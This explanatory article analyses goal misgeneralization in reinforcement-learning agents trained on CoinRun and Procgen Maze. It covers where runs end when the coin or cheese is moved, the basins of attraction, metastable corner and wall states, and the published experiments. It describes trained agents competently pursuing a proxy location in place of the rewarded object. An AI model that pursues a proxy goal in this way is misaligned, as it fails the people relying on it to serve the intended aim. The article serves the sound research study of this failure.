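# Where trained CoinRun and maze agents end up when the coin or cheese is moved: end states, basins and what decides between them

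## The games, the trained agents and the question of where runs end

CoinRun and Maze are simple video games used to study reinforcement learning, a way of training programs ("agents") by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Agents are rewarded for touching a coin in CoinRun and a piece of cheese in Maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on versions of the games in which the coin was always at the far end of the level and the cheese was always in the top-right corner, then moved the coin and the cheese. The agents could still jump gaps and navigate mazes, but many runs ended where the object used to be, without the agent having touched it.

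Most discussions treat this result as an example of an agent learning the wrong goal. It also raises questions about the agent's movement, such as how many end points a level has, which starting positions lead to each, and what makes a run end at one rather than another.

### The two games

Both games come from Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test whether agents can handle levels they never trained on. A generator builds each level from a random seed. Here, a level means one such layout, with the walls, hazards and goal object where the generator put them. Once the level is built, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses an action.

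CoinRun is a side-view platform game. The player starts at the far left and the coin stands at the far right, next to a wall in the version that Langosco and colleagues used. Saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth lie between them. The generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles. The Procgen version does not paint the player's velocity onto the picture, as an earlier version did, so two moments can look identical and still lead to different outcomes.

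Maze is a simpler game, in which a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and moves up, down, left or right until it finds the only piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3x3 to 25x25 squares and are generated with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with every room walled off from its neighbours, then goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall only if there is no route yet between the rooms on either side. It stops when all the rooms are connected. This rule prevents loops, so there is a unique shortest path between any two squares, as Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

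The rooms occupy every second square of the grid, so a full-size maze has 13 × 13 = 169 rooms and 168 passages between them, or 337 open squares in all. The smallest maze has seven open squares. Because there are so few squares, the maze agent is much easier to map than the CoinRun agent, whose state includes speeds and the positions of enemies.

### How the agents learned

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a while, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. It limits each change so that the new policy stays close to the one that played.

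The policy is the network's rule for turning the current image into probabilities over actions, and the part of the network that computes it is called the actor. A second part, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate is what "expected" refers to in the description of PPO. The actor and critic share the convolutional layers that process the image and differ only in the layers on top. During a test, only the actor determines the agent's actions.

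The shared layers follow the IMPALA design without its memory component, and the network receives one picture at a time. It therefore has no record of where the mouse has been, and in a given maze its action probabilities depend only on the mouse's current square. The maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

By default, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit badly to small sets of levels and need as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they trained on. These agents had ten times that many, so memorized routes are unlikely to explain where they went when the coin or cheese was moved.

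Touching the coin or the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode (one attempt at one level). Nothing else in CoinRun gave a reward. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin reached 100 steps later counted for about 9 instead of 10. This gave agents a mild incentive to take short routes, which was their only incentive besides reaching the object at all.

### What the moved coin and cheese revealed

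When the coin was at a random reachable spot, the CoinRun agent generally ran on to the end of the level. Similarly, the maze agent, trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner, went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues report that such behaviour was consistent across several training runs with different random seeds.

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea for the maze test in 2019. In his version, the agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, which is marked by a green arrow, and then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. Hubinger treated the end of the maze as the intended goal and the arrow as the misleading stand-in, whereas Langosco and colleagues treated the object as the goal and the place as the stand-in. In both designs, object and place coincide throughout training, so which one is the "right" goal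 depends on the designer's intention and not on anything the agent met while learning.

*Goal misgeneralization* is competent behaviour in a new setting that serves a different aim from the one rewarded in training. A CoinRun agent that falls into the first chasm doesn't count, because it has simply played badly. The reward was also correct, since training never rewarded the agents for reaching a wall or a corner. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), who coined the term, add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the agent must be able to carry out the intended task in the new setting. Their definition doesn't require the agent to have an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues also give a probabilistic definition, but the plain one is enough to describe the behaviour.

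A *proxy* is a feature, such as a place or a direction, that went with the reward in training but wasn't what earned it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal through behaviour. The best way to play for the proxy is much like the best way to play for the true goal in most training levels, but radically different in some new levels.

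Similar experiments have used different agents. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with another training algorithm and a network that does have memory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own grid mazes, with the special corner at the top left. Both groups also found agents that favoured the old location, which suggests that the effect does not depend on one network, but their numbers apply only to their own agents.

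### Two maze agents that are easy to confuse

A more serious mistake is to confuse Langosco and colleagues' maze agents with one another. They trained one agent with the cheese in a fixed corner square, and others with the cheese placed at random within a larger region at the top right. Mini and colleagues, who later analysed the networks' internals, count fifteen agents, one for each n by n block from n = 1 to n = 15. They used n = 5 for most of their work, so the best-studied maze agent trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5x5 block.

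Langosco and colleagues describe the fixed-corner agent as ignoring the cheese and going to the corner. The 5x5 agent, however, reached the cheese in 71.4% of the test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues still present the 5x5 agent as a case of goal misgeneralization, which is reasonable given the other 28.6%. But this makes it easy to assume that its network behaves like the fixed-corner agent's.

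We should expect the 5x5 agent to respond to cheese more than the fixed-corner agent, because doing so would help it earn reward in training. When the cheese is always in the corner square, a policy can ignore it and still earn full reward. In the 5x5 case, going to the corner only gets the mouse near the cheese, and it still has to search. A network without memory cannot keep track of which squares it has tried, so it does much better if it uses the position of the cheese in the picture, at least over the last few steps.

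### Closed loops, attractors and basins

After training, the network no longer changes. It takes in a picture of the game and outputs an action, and the game then produces the next picture. The network and the game together form a *closed loop*, in which each state leads to the next with no outside input. For a given maze, with the walls and cheese fixed, the loop is a rule that takes the mouse from one open square to another.

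How strict the rule is depends on how an action is chosen from the action probabilities. The *greedy policy* always takes the most probable action, so each square has exactly one successor. The *sampled policy* draws an action at random from these probabilities, so two runs from the same square can take different paths.

An *attractor*, or end state, is a state or small set of states that runs enter and do not leave. Its *basin* is the set of all states in that level from which runs end there. As an invented example, take a corridor of seven squares with cheese on square 1. Suppose the greedy policy moves left from squares 2 and 3, moves right from squares 4, 5 and 6, and stays put on square 7. The two attractors are square 1, whose basin is squares 1 to 3, and square 7, whose basin is squares 4 to 7. Someone who started every run on square 4 would see them all end on square 7, and might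 conclude that the agent ignores cheese.

Touching the coin or the cheese ends the episode, so each is an attractor in every level, whatever the agent's policy or goal. A run that finishes at the coin may have headed for it or may have bumped into it on the way to the wall. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by computing how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. In CoinRun, death also ends the episode, so a run can end in a state that nobody would call a goal.

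The mazes have no loops, so accidental contact with the cheese is easy to identify. If the cheese lies on the only path from the start to the top-right corner, every run towards the corner reaches it, so such mazes can't be used to tell which of the two the mouse is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore kept only mazes with a *decision square*, the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split.

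Once the object has moved, no rule of the game ends a run at the corner or the end wall, so a run stays there only if the policy keeps choosing actions that leave the agent in place or bring it straight back. When actions are sampled from the policy, a run could leave the corner but might almost never do so before time runs out. Such a set of states is called *metastable*. For the fixed-corner agent, every successful training episode ended when the mouse entered the corner, so the network never had to choose an action from there, and whatever it does on reaching an empty corner is extrapolation.

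### Many levels or many start squares

Saying that an agent reaches the same place "from varied starts" can mean that runs begin at the usual spot in many levels, or that they begin at many squares of one level. Only starts of the second kind can map a basin, because a basin belongs to a single level.

The published runs are almost entirely of the first kind. In CoinRun the player always starts at the left, and the tests varied the level and the position of the coin. Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 maze seeds for each network and recorded one sampled run in each, always from the bottom-left corner. After they discarded mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the top-right 5x5 block, 5,239 runs remained. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 122 levels with the same walls and mouse starting position but the cheese in different places. Moving the cheese changes the level, so this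 experiment also tested only one start square per level.

Mini and colleagues examined the policy at every open square of individual mazes by feeding the network a picture with the mouse on each square in turn and recording the action probabilities. These probabilities describe single decisions, not whole runs, but if a network has no memory, one can chain the decisions together to work out where a run should go.

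An ordinary run gives information about every square on its route, because the maze network has no memory. A run that passes through a square continues as a fresh run from that square would, identically under the greedy policy and with the same odds under the sampled one. The run gives no information about the side branches, which in a large maze can hold most of the 337 squares. The figure of 71.4% is therefore a share of mazes, and it doesn't measure how much of any one maze leads to the cheese. Since each maze had only one sampled run, it also doesn't measure how often a second run from the same corner would have ended somewhere else.

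## Counting end states and their basins exactly

If an agent has no memory, its greedy actions at all the squares of a maze determine exactly how many end states there are and which squares lead to each. This follows from elementary facts about functions on finite sets.

### Why every greedy run ends in a cycle

Under the greedy policy, each square s has exactly one successor f(s), the square the mouse is on one step later. This is s itself if the mouse pushes against a wall or picks an action that does nothing. Procgen games have 15 actions, and *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) notes that only four of them do anything in Maze. The episode ends at the cheese, so we set f(cheese) = cheese.

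Drawing an arrow from every square s to f(s) gives a *functional graph*, a diagram where each point has exactly one outgoing arrow. In any such graph with finitely many points, every run ends in a cycle. In a maze with N squares, a run of N steps has N + 1 positions, counting the start, so at least two of them must be the same square. Since each square has only one successor, the run repeats the stretch between those two visits forever. The cycle may be a single square.

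The basins also partition the maze. Each square has only one future path, so it leads to exactly one cycle and belongs to exactly one basin. Both facts are standard mathematics. Dash (2026) proves them in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* and applies them to trained agents.

A greedy agent without memory therefore can't recover from a mistake that leaves it where it was. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a room with four doors, three of them locked. An agent that misjudges which door is open walks up to a locked one and tries it. Nothing changes, so it keeps trying the same door until the episode ends.

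The same proof covers CoinRun if s stands for the full state of the game. But the game has far too many states to list, and an agent in a cycle need not stay in one place: it may be jumping up and down against the end wall.

### What a maze without loops adds

The results in this part follow from the proof above and the fact that Procgen mazes have no loops. They do not come from Dash or from the published studies of the maze agent.

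A cycle of three or more squares would require a closed circuit, and these mazes have none. A greedy run that does not reach the cheese therefore ends with the mouse either staying on one square or moving back and forth forever between two adjacent squares.

A greedy run therefore either takes the shortest route to the cheese or never gets there. A run that reaches the cheese can't have visited any square twice, because it would then have been stuck in a cycle. In a maze without loops, the only route that never repeats a square is the shortest one. That route has at most 336 steps in the largest mazes. Maze episodes stop after 500 steps, according to Ramanauskas and Şimşek, so the time limit never cuts off a greedy run that would have reached the cheese.

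The number of end states has a simple formula. A connected maze of N squares without loops has N − 1 pairs of adjacent squares. Suppose the policy has R resting squares (counting the cheese) and S swaps. The other N − R squares each send the mouse across one adjacent pair. Two squares send it across the same pair only when they form a swap, so the mouse crosses N − R − S different pairs. This leaves (N − 1) − (N − R − S) = R + S − 1 pairs that it crosses in neither direction. Since R + S is the number of attractors:

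**number of attractors = 1 + number of adjacent pairs that the policy crosses in neither direction**

The borders between basins are exactly the uncrossed pairs, the neighbouring squares where neither arrow points to the other square. Putting a wall across each of these pairs would cut the maze into R + S connected pieces. No run leaves its piece, so each piece contains at least one attractor. Since there are only R + S attractors, each piece contains exactly one and is a single basin. Every basin is therefore a connected region of the maze.

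It is hard for a policy to have the cheese as its only end state. In a full-size maze, the mouse would have to cross all 336 adjacent pairs of squares, so each of the 336 squares other than the cheese would need an arrow pointing along the route to the cheese. A single wrong arrow creates a second end state, and the mouse ends up there if it starts from the square with that arrow or from any square whose route to the cheese passes through it.

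The damage from a wrong arrow depends on where it is. At the tip of a dead end it cuts off only one square from the cheese, but next to the cheese it can cut off nearly the whole maze. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a paper that uses maze problems to study reasoning models, describes mazes from Kruskal's algorithm as biased towards short local connections and dead ends, so at many squares a wrong arrow would cut off few others. A trained policy could easily have many end states that almost no run from the usual start would reach, so the number of end states matters less than the sizes of their basins.

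These results don't carry over to every variant of the game. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran most of their experiments in 5x5 mazes without dead ends. A maze without loops always has dead ends, so their mazes must contain loops. A greedy agent could in principle circle a block of walls in such a maze forever.

### A worked maze

An invented example maze has ten squares. Squares 1 to 7 run from the start to the top-right corner. A branch leaves this path at square 3, the decision square, and ends at the cheese.

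```
1 - 2 - 3 - 4 - 5 - 6 - 7   (corner)
        |
        a - b - c           (cheese)
```

Suppose first that the greedy policy heads for the corner from squares 1 to 6 and stays at square 7. On the branch, it moves from a back to 3 and from b to c. The corner's basin then has eight squares (1 to 7 and a), and the cheese's basin has two (b and c). Squares a and b are the only neighbouring pair that the mouse never crosses between in either direction, so the formula gives two attractors, which matches the two basins.

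If the policy changes only at the decision square, so that the mouse moves from 3 to a, the run from the start still doesn't reach the cheese, because the mouse still moves from a back to 3. The pair {3, a} becomes a swap, and its basin is squares 1, 2, 3 and a. The corner's basin shrinks to squares 4 to 7, and the cheese's basin is still only b and c. There are now three attractors, because the mouse no longer crosses between 3 and 4 either.

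If a also changes and sends the mouse to b, the swap disappears. The cheese's basin grows to six squares, including the start, and the corner's stays at four. The only uncrossed pair is 3 and 4.

So an agent that makes the right choice at the decision square can still end up at neither the cheese nor the corner. The order of the changes also matters. If a changes before 3 does, the cheese's basin gains one square, the run from the start still ends at the corner, and no swap ever appears. Someone who only watched runs from square 1 would see no difference between that policy and the original one.

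### When the agent samples its actions

Mini and colleagues recorded runs of the sampled policy. The softmax function, the usual last step in such a network, gives every action a probability above zero, so the mouse has some chance of walking straight to the cheese from any square. That chance may be tiny, but it has a fixed lower limit for a given maze, so a run with unlimited time would reach the cheese with probability 1. Strictly speaking, the cheese is the only attractor and the corner is metastable.

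Whether this matters depends on how long the mouse takes to leave. In the worked maze, suppose the mouse moves towards the corner with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1 on each of squares 4 to 7. At square 7, a move towards the corner leaves the mouse where it is, so getting from 7 to 6 takes 1/0.1 = 10 steps on average.

For the squares before it, let T be the average time to get one square further from the corner, and let T′ be the same quantity for the next square towards the corner. Each attempt takes one step, and nine times out of ten the step goes the wrong way, so the mouse has to undo it and try again. Therefore T = 1 + 0.9(T′ + T), which simplifies to T = 10 + 9T′. The four averages are:

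- from 7 to 6: 10 steps
- from 6 to 5: 100 steps
- from 5 to 4: 910 steps
- from 4 to 3: 8,200 steps

An agent in the corner takes 9,220 steps on average to get back to the decision square (square 3). With a limit of 500 steps, only about 5% of runs that reach the corner would make it back in time, so for most purposes the corner is an end state.

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same calculation gives about 41 steps, and nearly every run would get back to square 3 well before the limit. The greedy policy is the same in both cases, so the functional graph has the same arrows and basins and doesn't show this difference.

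Corridor length matters as much as the policy's confidence. One more square of corridor raises the average from 9,220 steps to 83,030 in the first case, but only from about 41 to about 74 in the second. A corner at the end of a long corridor can keep the mouse there for a whole episode even if the policy has fairly low confidence at each step.

A mouse that gets back to the decision square may still return to the corner instead of reaching the cheese. The table below shows the four versions of the worked maze, assuming that at every square the mouse follows the greedy arrow with probability 0.9 and goes the other way with probability 0.1. At square 3, "the other way" means the other branch, and the mouse never goes back to square 2.

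| Greedy move at 3 | Greedy move at a | Where the greedy run from square 1 ends | Sampled runs from square 1 that reach the cheese before the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 4 | to 3 | corner | 1% |
| to 4 | to b | corner | 10% |
| to a | to 3 | swap between 3 and a | 48% |
| to a | to b | cheese | 90% |

Under the greedy policy, the mouse gets stuck in the swap, and no run from the start reaches the cheese or the corner. When the agent samples its actions, the mouse leaves the swap after 10 steps on average and is then about equally likely to reach either destination. The same network would therefore score 0% or about 48%, depending only on whether the experimenter used greedy or sampled actions. The corner is much more stable than the swap. In the first row of the table, a mouse that starts at the corner needs more than 800,000 steps on average to reach the cheese.

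Randomness can therefore help an agent recover from mistakes, and in some settings acting randomly is the best that an agent without memory can do. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to label pictures of clothing by guessing until it got the label right. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess forever. The best policy without memory guesses at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of the agent's confidence in it. For example, an agent that is 80% sure of one label and 20% sure of another should guess the first twice as often as the second.

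In the same paper, Ghosh and colleagues trained a PPO agent on only 50 Procgen mazes. Its performance on new mazes fell as training went on, and it finished below the random policy it had started with. Metastable states could explain this, because a random policy has no strong traps, while a policy that has learned from too few mazes can give high probability to wrong moves. The experiment measured reward and not where the runs ended, so it isn't direct evidence of trapping.

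A random walk is still a poor way to find the cheese. Even in the small mazes without dead ends that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, a random agent took 96 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 4 for a trained agent. They also found agents that solved more than half of the test levels and got stuck in the rest, but report that this was rare.

### Basins in trained gridworld agents

Dash computed full functional graphs for networks trained outside Procgen. Unlike the maze agent, these agents move on a small open grid, mostly 8 by 8 squares, and receive the coordinates of their own square and of a goal square instead of a picture. The network estimates the value of each square for the given goal, and the agent steps to the neighbouring square with the highest estimate. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

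Dash trained 20 agents in the main setting, identical except for the random seed, for 500 episodes each. Dash then tested each agent on every combination of start and goal, allowing 16 steps to reach the goal. The published CoinRun and maze tests don't cover every start square in this way. The agents reached the goal in 44% of cases on average, but individual agents ranged from 26% to 67%. Training performance predicted these rates poorly. For example, the agent that scored 26% had one of the better training records.

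Even for a single agent, the functional graphs differ greatly between goal positions. One network reached goal (3,4) from every start. For goal (4,3), diagonally next to it, most starts led to a large cycle elsewhere. For goal (7,3), no start led to the goal, and the runs ended in several different places.

An open grid has loops, but the way these agents choose actions almost rules out getting stuck in a circuit longer than a swap, though Dash does not make this point. After any step, the agent can go straight back. It picks the best option, so the square it occupies two steps later has an estimated value at least as high as the square it left. The values can't keep rising around a closed circuit, so squares two steps apart would have to be exactly tied. Without ties, the only possible end states are again resting squares (usually against the edge of the grid) and swaps.

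Dash also looked for a way to predict, with little computation, which goals an agent would fail to reach. *Local goal support* is the share of squares next to the goal from which the agent's greedy move enters the goal. If it is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other square, because every route passes through one of those neighboring squares.

Low but non-zero support was also a strong warning sign. Dash counted a goal as a failure if fewer than a quarter of starts reached it, and predicted failure whenever local support was 0.5 or less. In the main setting, 92.1% of the goals this rule flagged were failures (precision), and it flagged 92.9% of all failures (recall). Flagging every goal would have given a precision of only about 52%, the share of all goals that were failures. The rule worked nearly as well with a larger grid, with walls that formed a bottleneck, and with other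 training methods.

High support is weaker evidence of success, because a policy can choose correctly next to the goal and wrongly everywhere else. In the worked maze, square b sends the mouse to the cheese in all four versions, so local support is always complete, yet the cheese's basin ranges from two squares to six. Dash found the same thing in trained agents. In the main setting, 34 goals placed away from the edges had full local support but success below 75%. For these goals, the largest *competing basin* (one that leads somewhere other than the goal) covered 32% of the grid on average.

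Across all five settings, Dash built 7,760 functional graphs, one for each agent and goal. In 54% of them, one competing basin covered at least half of the grid and was larger than the goal's basin. The goal's basin covered at least three quarters of the grid in only 17%. These percentages aren't estimates for the maze agent, which trained for much longer and is far more competent. The method does carry over, because Mini and colleagues' square-by-square readings of the maze network give the same kind of list.

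When there are too many states to list, researchers have to estimate end states from simulated runs. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) start many runs at random positions, stop them after a fixed number of steps and count how many stopped in each place. Peaks away from the goal are candidate traps. Their first score is the total height of the significant peaks divided by the height of the peak at the goal. For the second score, they restart the agent at each peak and discount the peaks from which it goes on to reach the goal.

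Nasir and Zenati tested greedy agents on three gridworld layouts: a simple wall, scattered blocks and a U-shaped obstacle designed as a trap. In the U-shaped layout, both scores were 1.98 after 750 training episodes, so every significant peak was a real trap. After 1,200 episodes, the first score was still 1.23, but the second had dropped to 0.07. Most of the remaining peaks were places that runs passed through on the way to the goal. They present this as a success, and it mostly is, but by their definition a second score above zero means at least one trap remained.

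Their distinction also applies to sampled runs in Procgen mazes. A mouse in the corner when the episode stops may be trapped there or about to leave. Because the maze agent has no memory, restarting it repeatedly from the corner would measure how long it stays there.

### What memory changes

All the counting above requires that the mouse's square determine its next move, or at least the probability of each possible move. An agent with memory can move differently on two visits to the same square. The proof about cycles can still apply, but only to the game state and the memory contents taken together. A square may then belong to several basins, depending on what the agent remembers when it gets there.

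Memory could also help an agent escape. In the example with the locked doors, an agent that remembers a failed attempt can try another door. Ghosh and colleagues built an agent that keeps several estimates of each action's value and adjusts their weights during an episode according to how well each one predicts what happens. After training on 200 Procgen mazes, it solved 31% of new levels, compared with 24% for a version without this adjustment. After training on 1,000, it solved 79%, compared with 75%, a gap no larger than the spread between training runs.

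The most detailed study of end states in agents with memory is *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026). They trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, on small mazes and on Procgen games including CoinRun. Each agent played the same level several times in a row. When it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its memory intact, so it could use what it had learned in earlier attempts.

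After a few attempts, the agents settled into a routine and their internal states traced the same closed path in every episode. When Li and colleagues disturbed the internal state, it usually returned to the path quickly. They identify these paths as *limit cycles*, repeating paths that attract nearby ones. In Bossfight and Bigfish, two Procgen games in which enemies or other fish move on their own, the state took much longer to return.

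The resets help create the cycle. Every attempt begins at the same place, so a settled agent's memory receives nearly the same sequence of pictures each time. Li and colleagues prove that if each memory update brings different memory states closer together, a repeating input eventually leads every starting memory to the same repeating path.

But resets aren't sufficient. Replaying a recorded sequence of pictures to the network from 100,000 random memory states produced many cycles that were stable only because of the replay, since the network would have chosen actions that led to different pictures. The network chose the actions needed to keep a cycle going in only a few isolated groups of cycles.

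These limit cycles run through the goal and the reset over many episodes of successful play, unlike the end state of a mouse trapped in a corner, which stays in one part of the maze within a single episode. Li and colleagues also left the coin in its normal place, so their results don't show how many end states a level has for a CoinRun agent with memory, such as the one Shah and colleagues trained, once the coin has moved.

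## Tests with a moved coin: the pull towards the end of the CoinRun level

A CoinRun level has too many states to list, so the evidence about its end states comes from letting trained agents play and recording how each run finishes. When the coin is no longer at the end of the level, a run can finish in four ways:

- The agent touches the coin, which ends the run with a reward.
- The agent dies, for example by running into an enemy, which ends the run with no reward.
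- The agent gets stuck on the way and stays there until time runs out.
- The agent reaches the wall at the end of the level and stays there until time runs out.

Published results rarely separate all four. A low average reward could mean that agents died, got stuck or ran to the wall. Langosco and colleagues report two failure rates, but for different sets of runs. The first covers deaths and stuck runs on the training levels, and the second covers runs on the moved-coin levels that missed the coin and reached the end.

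### How often an agent hits a coin it can't see

A moved coin often lies on the agent's route. In Shah and colleagues' version of the game, the program picks a horizontal position and drops the coin there until it lands on something solid, so coins end up on the surfaces that the agent runs along and lands on. An agent that ignored coins would still touch many of them and could score 50%.

Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how a policy would do if it treated the coin as invisible. They report that even for the agent that had never encountered a moved coin in training, "the rate of goal misgeneralization is lower than this baseline". This means that the trained agent missed the coin less often than a coin-blind policy would. Their text describes the baseline as the rate at which the agent would capture an invisible coin, but the figure in the conference version plots the frequency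 of failure, and its baseline stands for a policy that completely fails to pursue the coin, so both numbers are rates of missing the coin.

That may reflect a slight attraction to the coin, but it could also come from how the runs were counted. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 touch the coin, 10 end in death and 40 reach the end wall. The rate of goal misgeneralization is 40%, because it counts only runs that reach the end, while the share of runs that miss the coin is 50%. If the baseline is the share that miss the coin, a trained agent's rate of goal misgeneralization could fall below it even if the agent doesn't respond to the coin. Langosco and colleagues' description of the baseline doesn't make clear which measure it uses.

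In a cleaner comparison, Shah and colleagues took agents trained with the coin at the end of the level and tested them with the coin made invisible. The agents earned nearly the same average reward as they did with a visible coin. Since each run earns either 10 or 0, they must have touched the coin about equally often. Shah and colleagues conclude that the agents hit the coin by chance on their way to the end.

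This result covers ten training runs with different random seeds. From each run, Shah and colleagues kept the version of the network with the best reward and tested it on 1,000 episodes in levels it had not trained on. The comparison is strong because only the coin's appearance changes, so the agent is equally skilled at jumping and avoiding enemies in both cases. An equal average could still hide opposite effects, with the agent moving towards the coin in some levels and jumping over it in others. The videos can't show how common either behaviour is, since Shah and colleagues describe them as cherry-picked.

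### A scripted agent that only moves right

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple agent as a different baseline. It ignores the picture and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together. They also trained a standard agent for as long and on as many levels as Langosco and colleagues had, and tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places.

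The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the scripted agent in 55.50%. These scores differ from those of Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues report that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the two baselines differed.

The gap of 3.63 percentage points is about 1,800 levels out of 50,000. If both agents played that many levels, chance differences between levels would typically account for only about 0.3 points, so the gap is real for this trained agent. Another training run might give a larger or smaller gap.

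Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent scored higher because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more coins, and so touches more of them by accident. When they watched the trained agent play, it did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving right after passing it.

The gap between the two scores looks oddly small. If coins are spread evenly along the level and both agents touch the same share of the coins they pass, each agent's score is proportional to how far it gets on average. The trained agent would then need to get only 6.5% further than the scripted one (59.13/55.50 = 1.065). We would expect 200 million steps of training to give a bigger advantage over random hopping. If the trained agent does get more than 6.5% further, it must touch a smaller share of the coins it passes, perhaps because it clears obstacles in fewer,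 longer jumps.

Armstrong and colleagues don't report how far either agent got. Running the scripted agent on ordinary levels, where it has to get past every hazard to reach the coin, could show how often it survives.

The scores also don't rule out a weak attraction to the coin. The scripted agent lacks the trained agent's skill and can't see the picture, and either difference could produce the gap. Shah and colleagues' test with the invisible coin is better evidence on this point, although it used other agents.

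The scripted agent is more useful for judging what can be inferred from the end state. A CoinRun level runs from left to right and ends at a wall. Any policy that mostly presses right will finish there if nothing kills or blocks it first, whether or not it has learned anything. Ending at the wall is therefore weak evidence about what training did to the policy. How the agent got there is better evidence, since timing a jump over a saw or a pacing enemy takes more than pressing right. The way it got there also matters for calling the behaviour goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to be competent. In a maze, by contrast, an agent that only pressed up and right would soon get stuck behind a wall, so reaching the top-right corner takes some skill at navigation.

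Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent touched the coin in nearly six levels out of ten, and each of those runs ended at the coin. Retellings of the experiment often leave out these accidental contacts. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent "ignores the coin and goes to the end of the level regardless". This is a fair summary of how little the coin affects the policy, but it is wrong about where most runs end.

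### What happens at the wall

Armstrong and colleagues show a run in which the trained agent has reached the right-hand wall and the coin is still visible behind the agent, at the bottom of the picture. The agent jumps up and down against the wall and never turns back. The level stops after 1,000 steps if nothing else ends it. In the same situation, an agent trained with their own method, ACE, went back and got the coin, so the coin was within reach.

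The end state here is a set of states in which the agent's horizontal position is fixed while its height and vertical speed keep changing. This set is metastable when actions are sampled from the policy.

Runs also get stuck away from the wall. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent stays on the left side of the level and doesn't approach the monsters near the coin. They describe it as "too afraid", and apologise for the anthropomorphism. The scripted agent would have kept going right, so the trained policy is more than a rule for pressing right with better-timed jumps. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often runs get stuck like this, or whether the agent would move on if it had more time.

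Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, provide some evidence about how hard it is to get the agent away from the wall. They trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun, then let it ask for help on levels with a moved coin. Whenever it asked, a second agent that had trained on such levels supplied the action. In one set of experiments, the first agent asked when its action probabilities indicated unusual uncertainty, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. They set the thresholds for asking using its behaviour on ordinary levels and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

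The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise there is no coin to find. A simpler explanation is that the agent never saw a wall without a coin beside it in training, just as the maze agent never saw an empty corner. A coin in the middle of the level was just as new, but it seems to have had little effect on the action probabilities.

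The agent can be uncertain at the wall and still be unlikely to leave, because the wall makes several actions have the same effect. A policy split evenly between pressing right, jumping right and jumping straight up would look very uncertain but keep the agent at the wall. To estimate how long a run stays there, we would need the total probability of moves to the left and how often they come one after another, which Trinh and colleagues do not report.

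Their results do show that it is better not to wait until the wall to ask for help. All the methods that ask when the agent is uncertain about its action did better than no help, but asking at random moments did significantly better still. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring in the second agent earlier, often before the first one has passed the coin.

### The actor moves right and the critic values the wall

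The ordinary tests can't show whether the agent is heading for the wall or simply moving right, because both lead to the same place. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after passing through it, while one that just moves right should keep going.

The agent reached the permeable wall in 114 runs, and in every one it went through and kept moving right. If the runs were independent, it is very likely that the agent would go through more than 97% of the time. So the wall ends ordinary runs by blocking the agent, and the policy doesn't treat it as a destination. The end state at the wall is produced by the policy and the game together, since making the wall permeable removes it even though the network is unchanged.

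The test is limited because the images beyond the wall are unlike anything in training. It shows that the agent doesn't stay at the wall and keeps pressing right for a while beyond it. It doesn't show that the agent would move right from every position in a level, and Armstrong and colleagues' run that got stuck on the left suggests it wouldn't.

The critic's value estimates don't match the actor's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor moved on from there.

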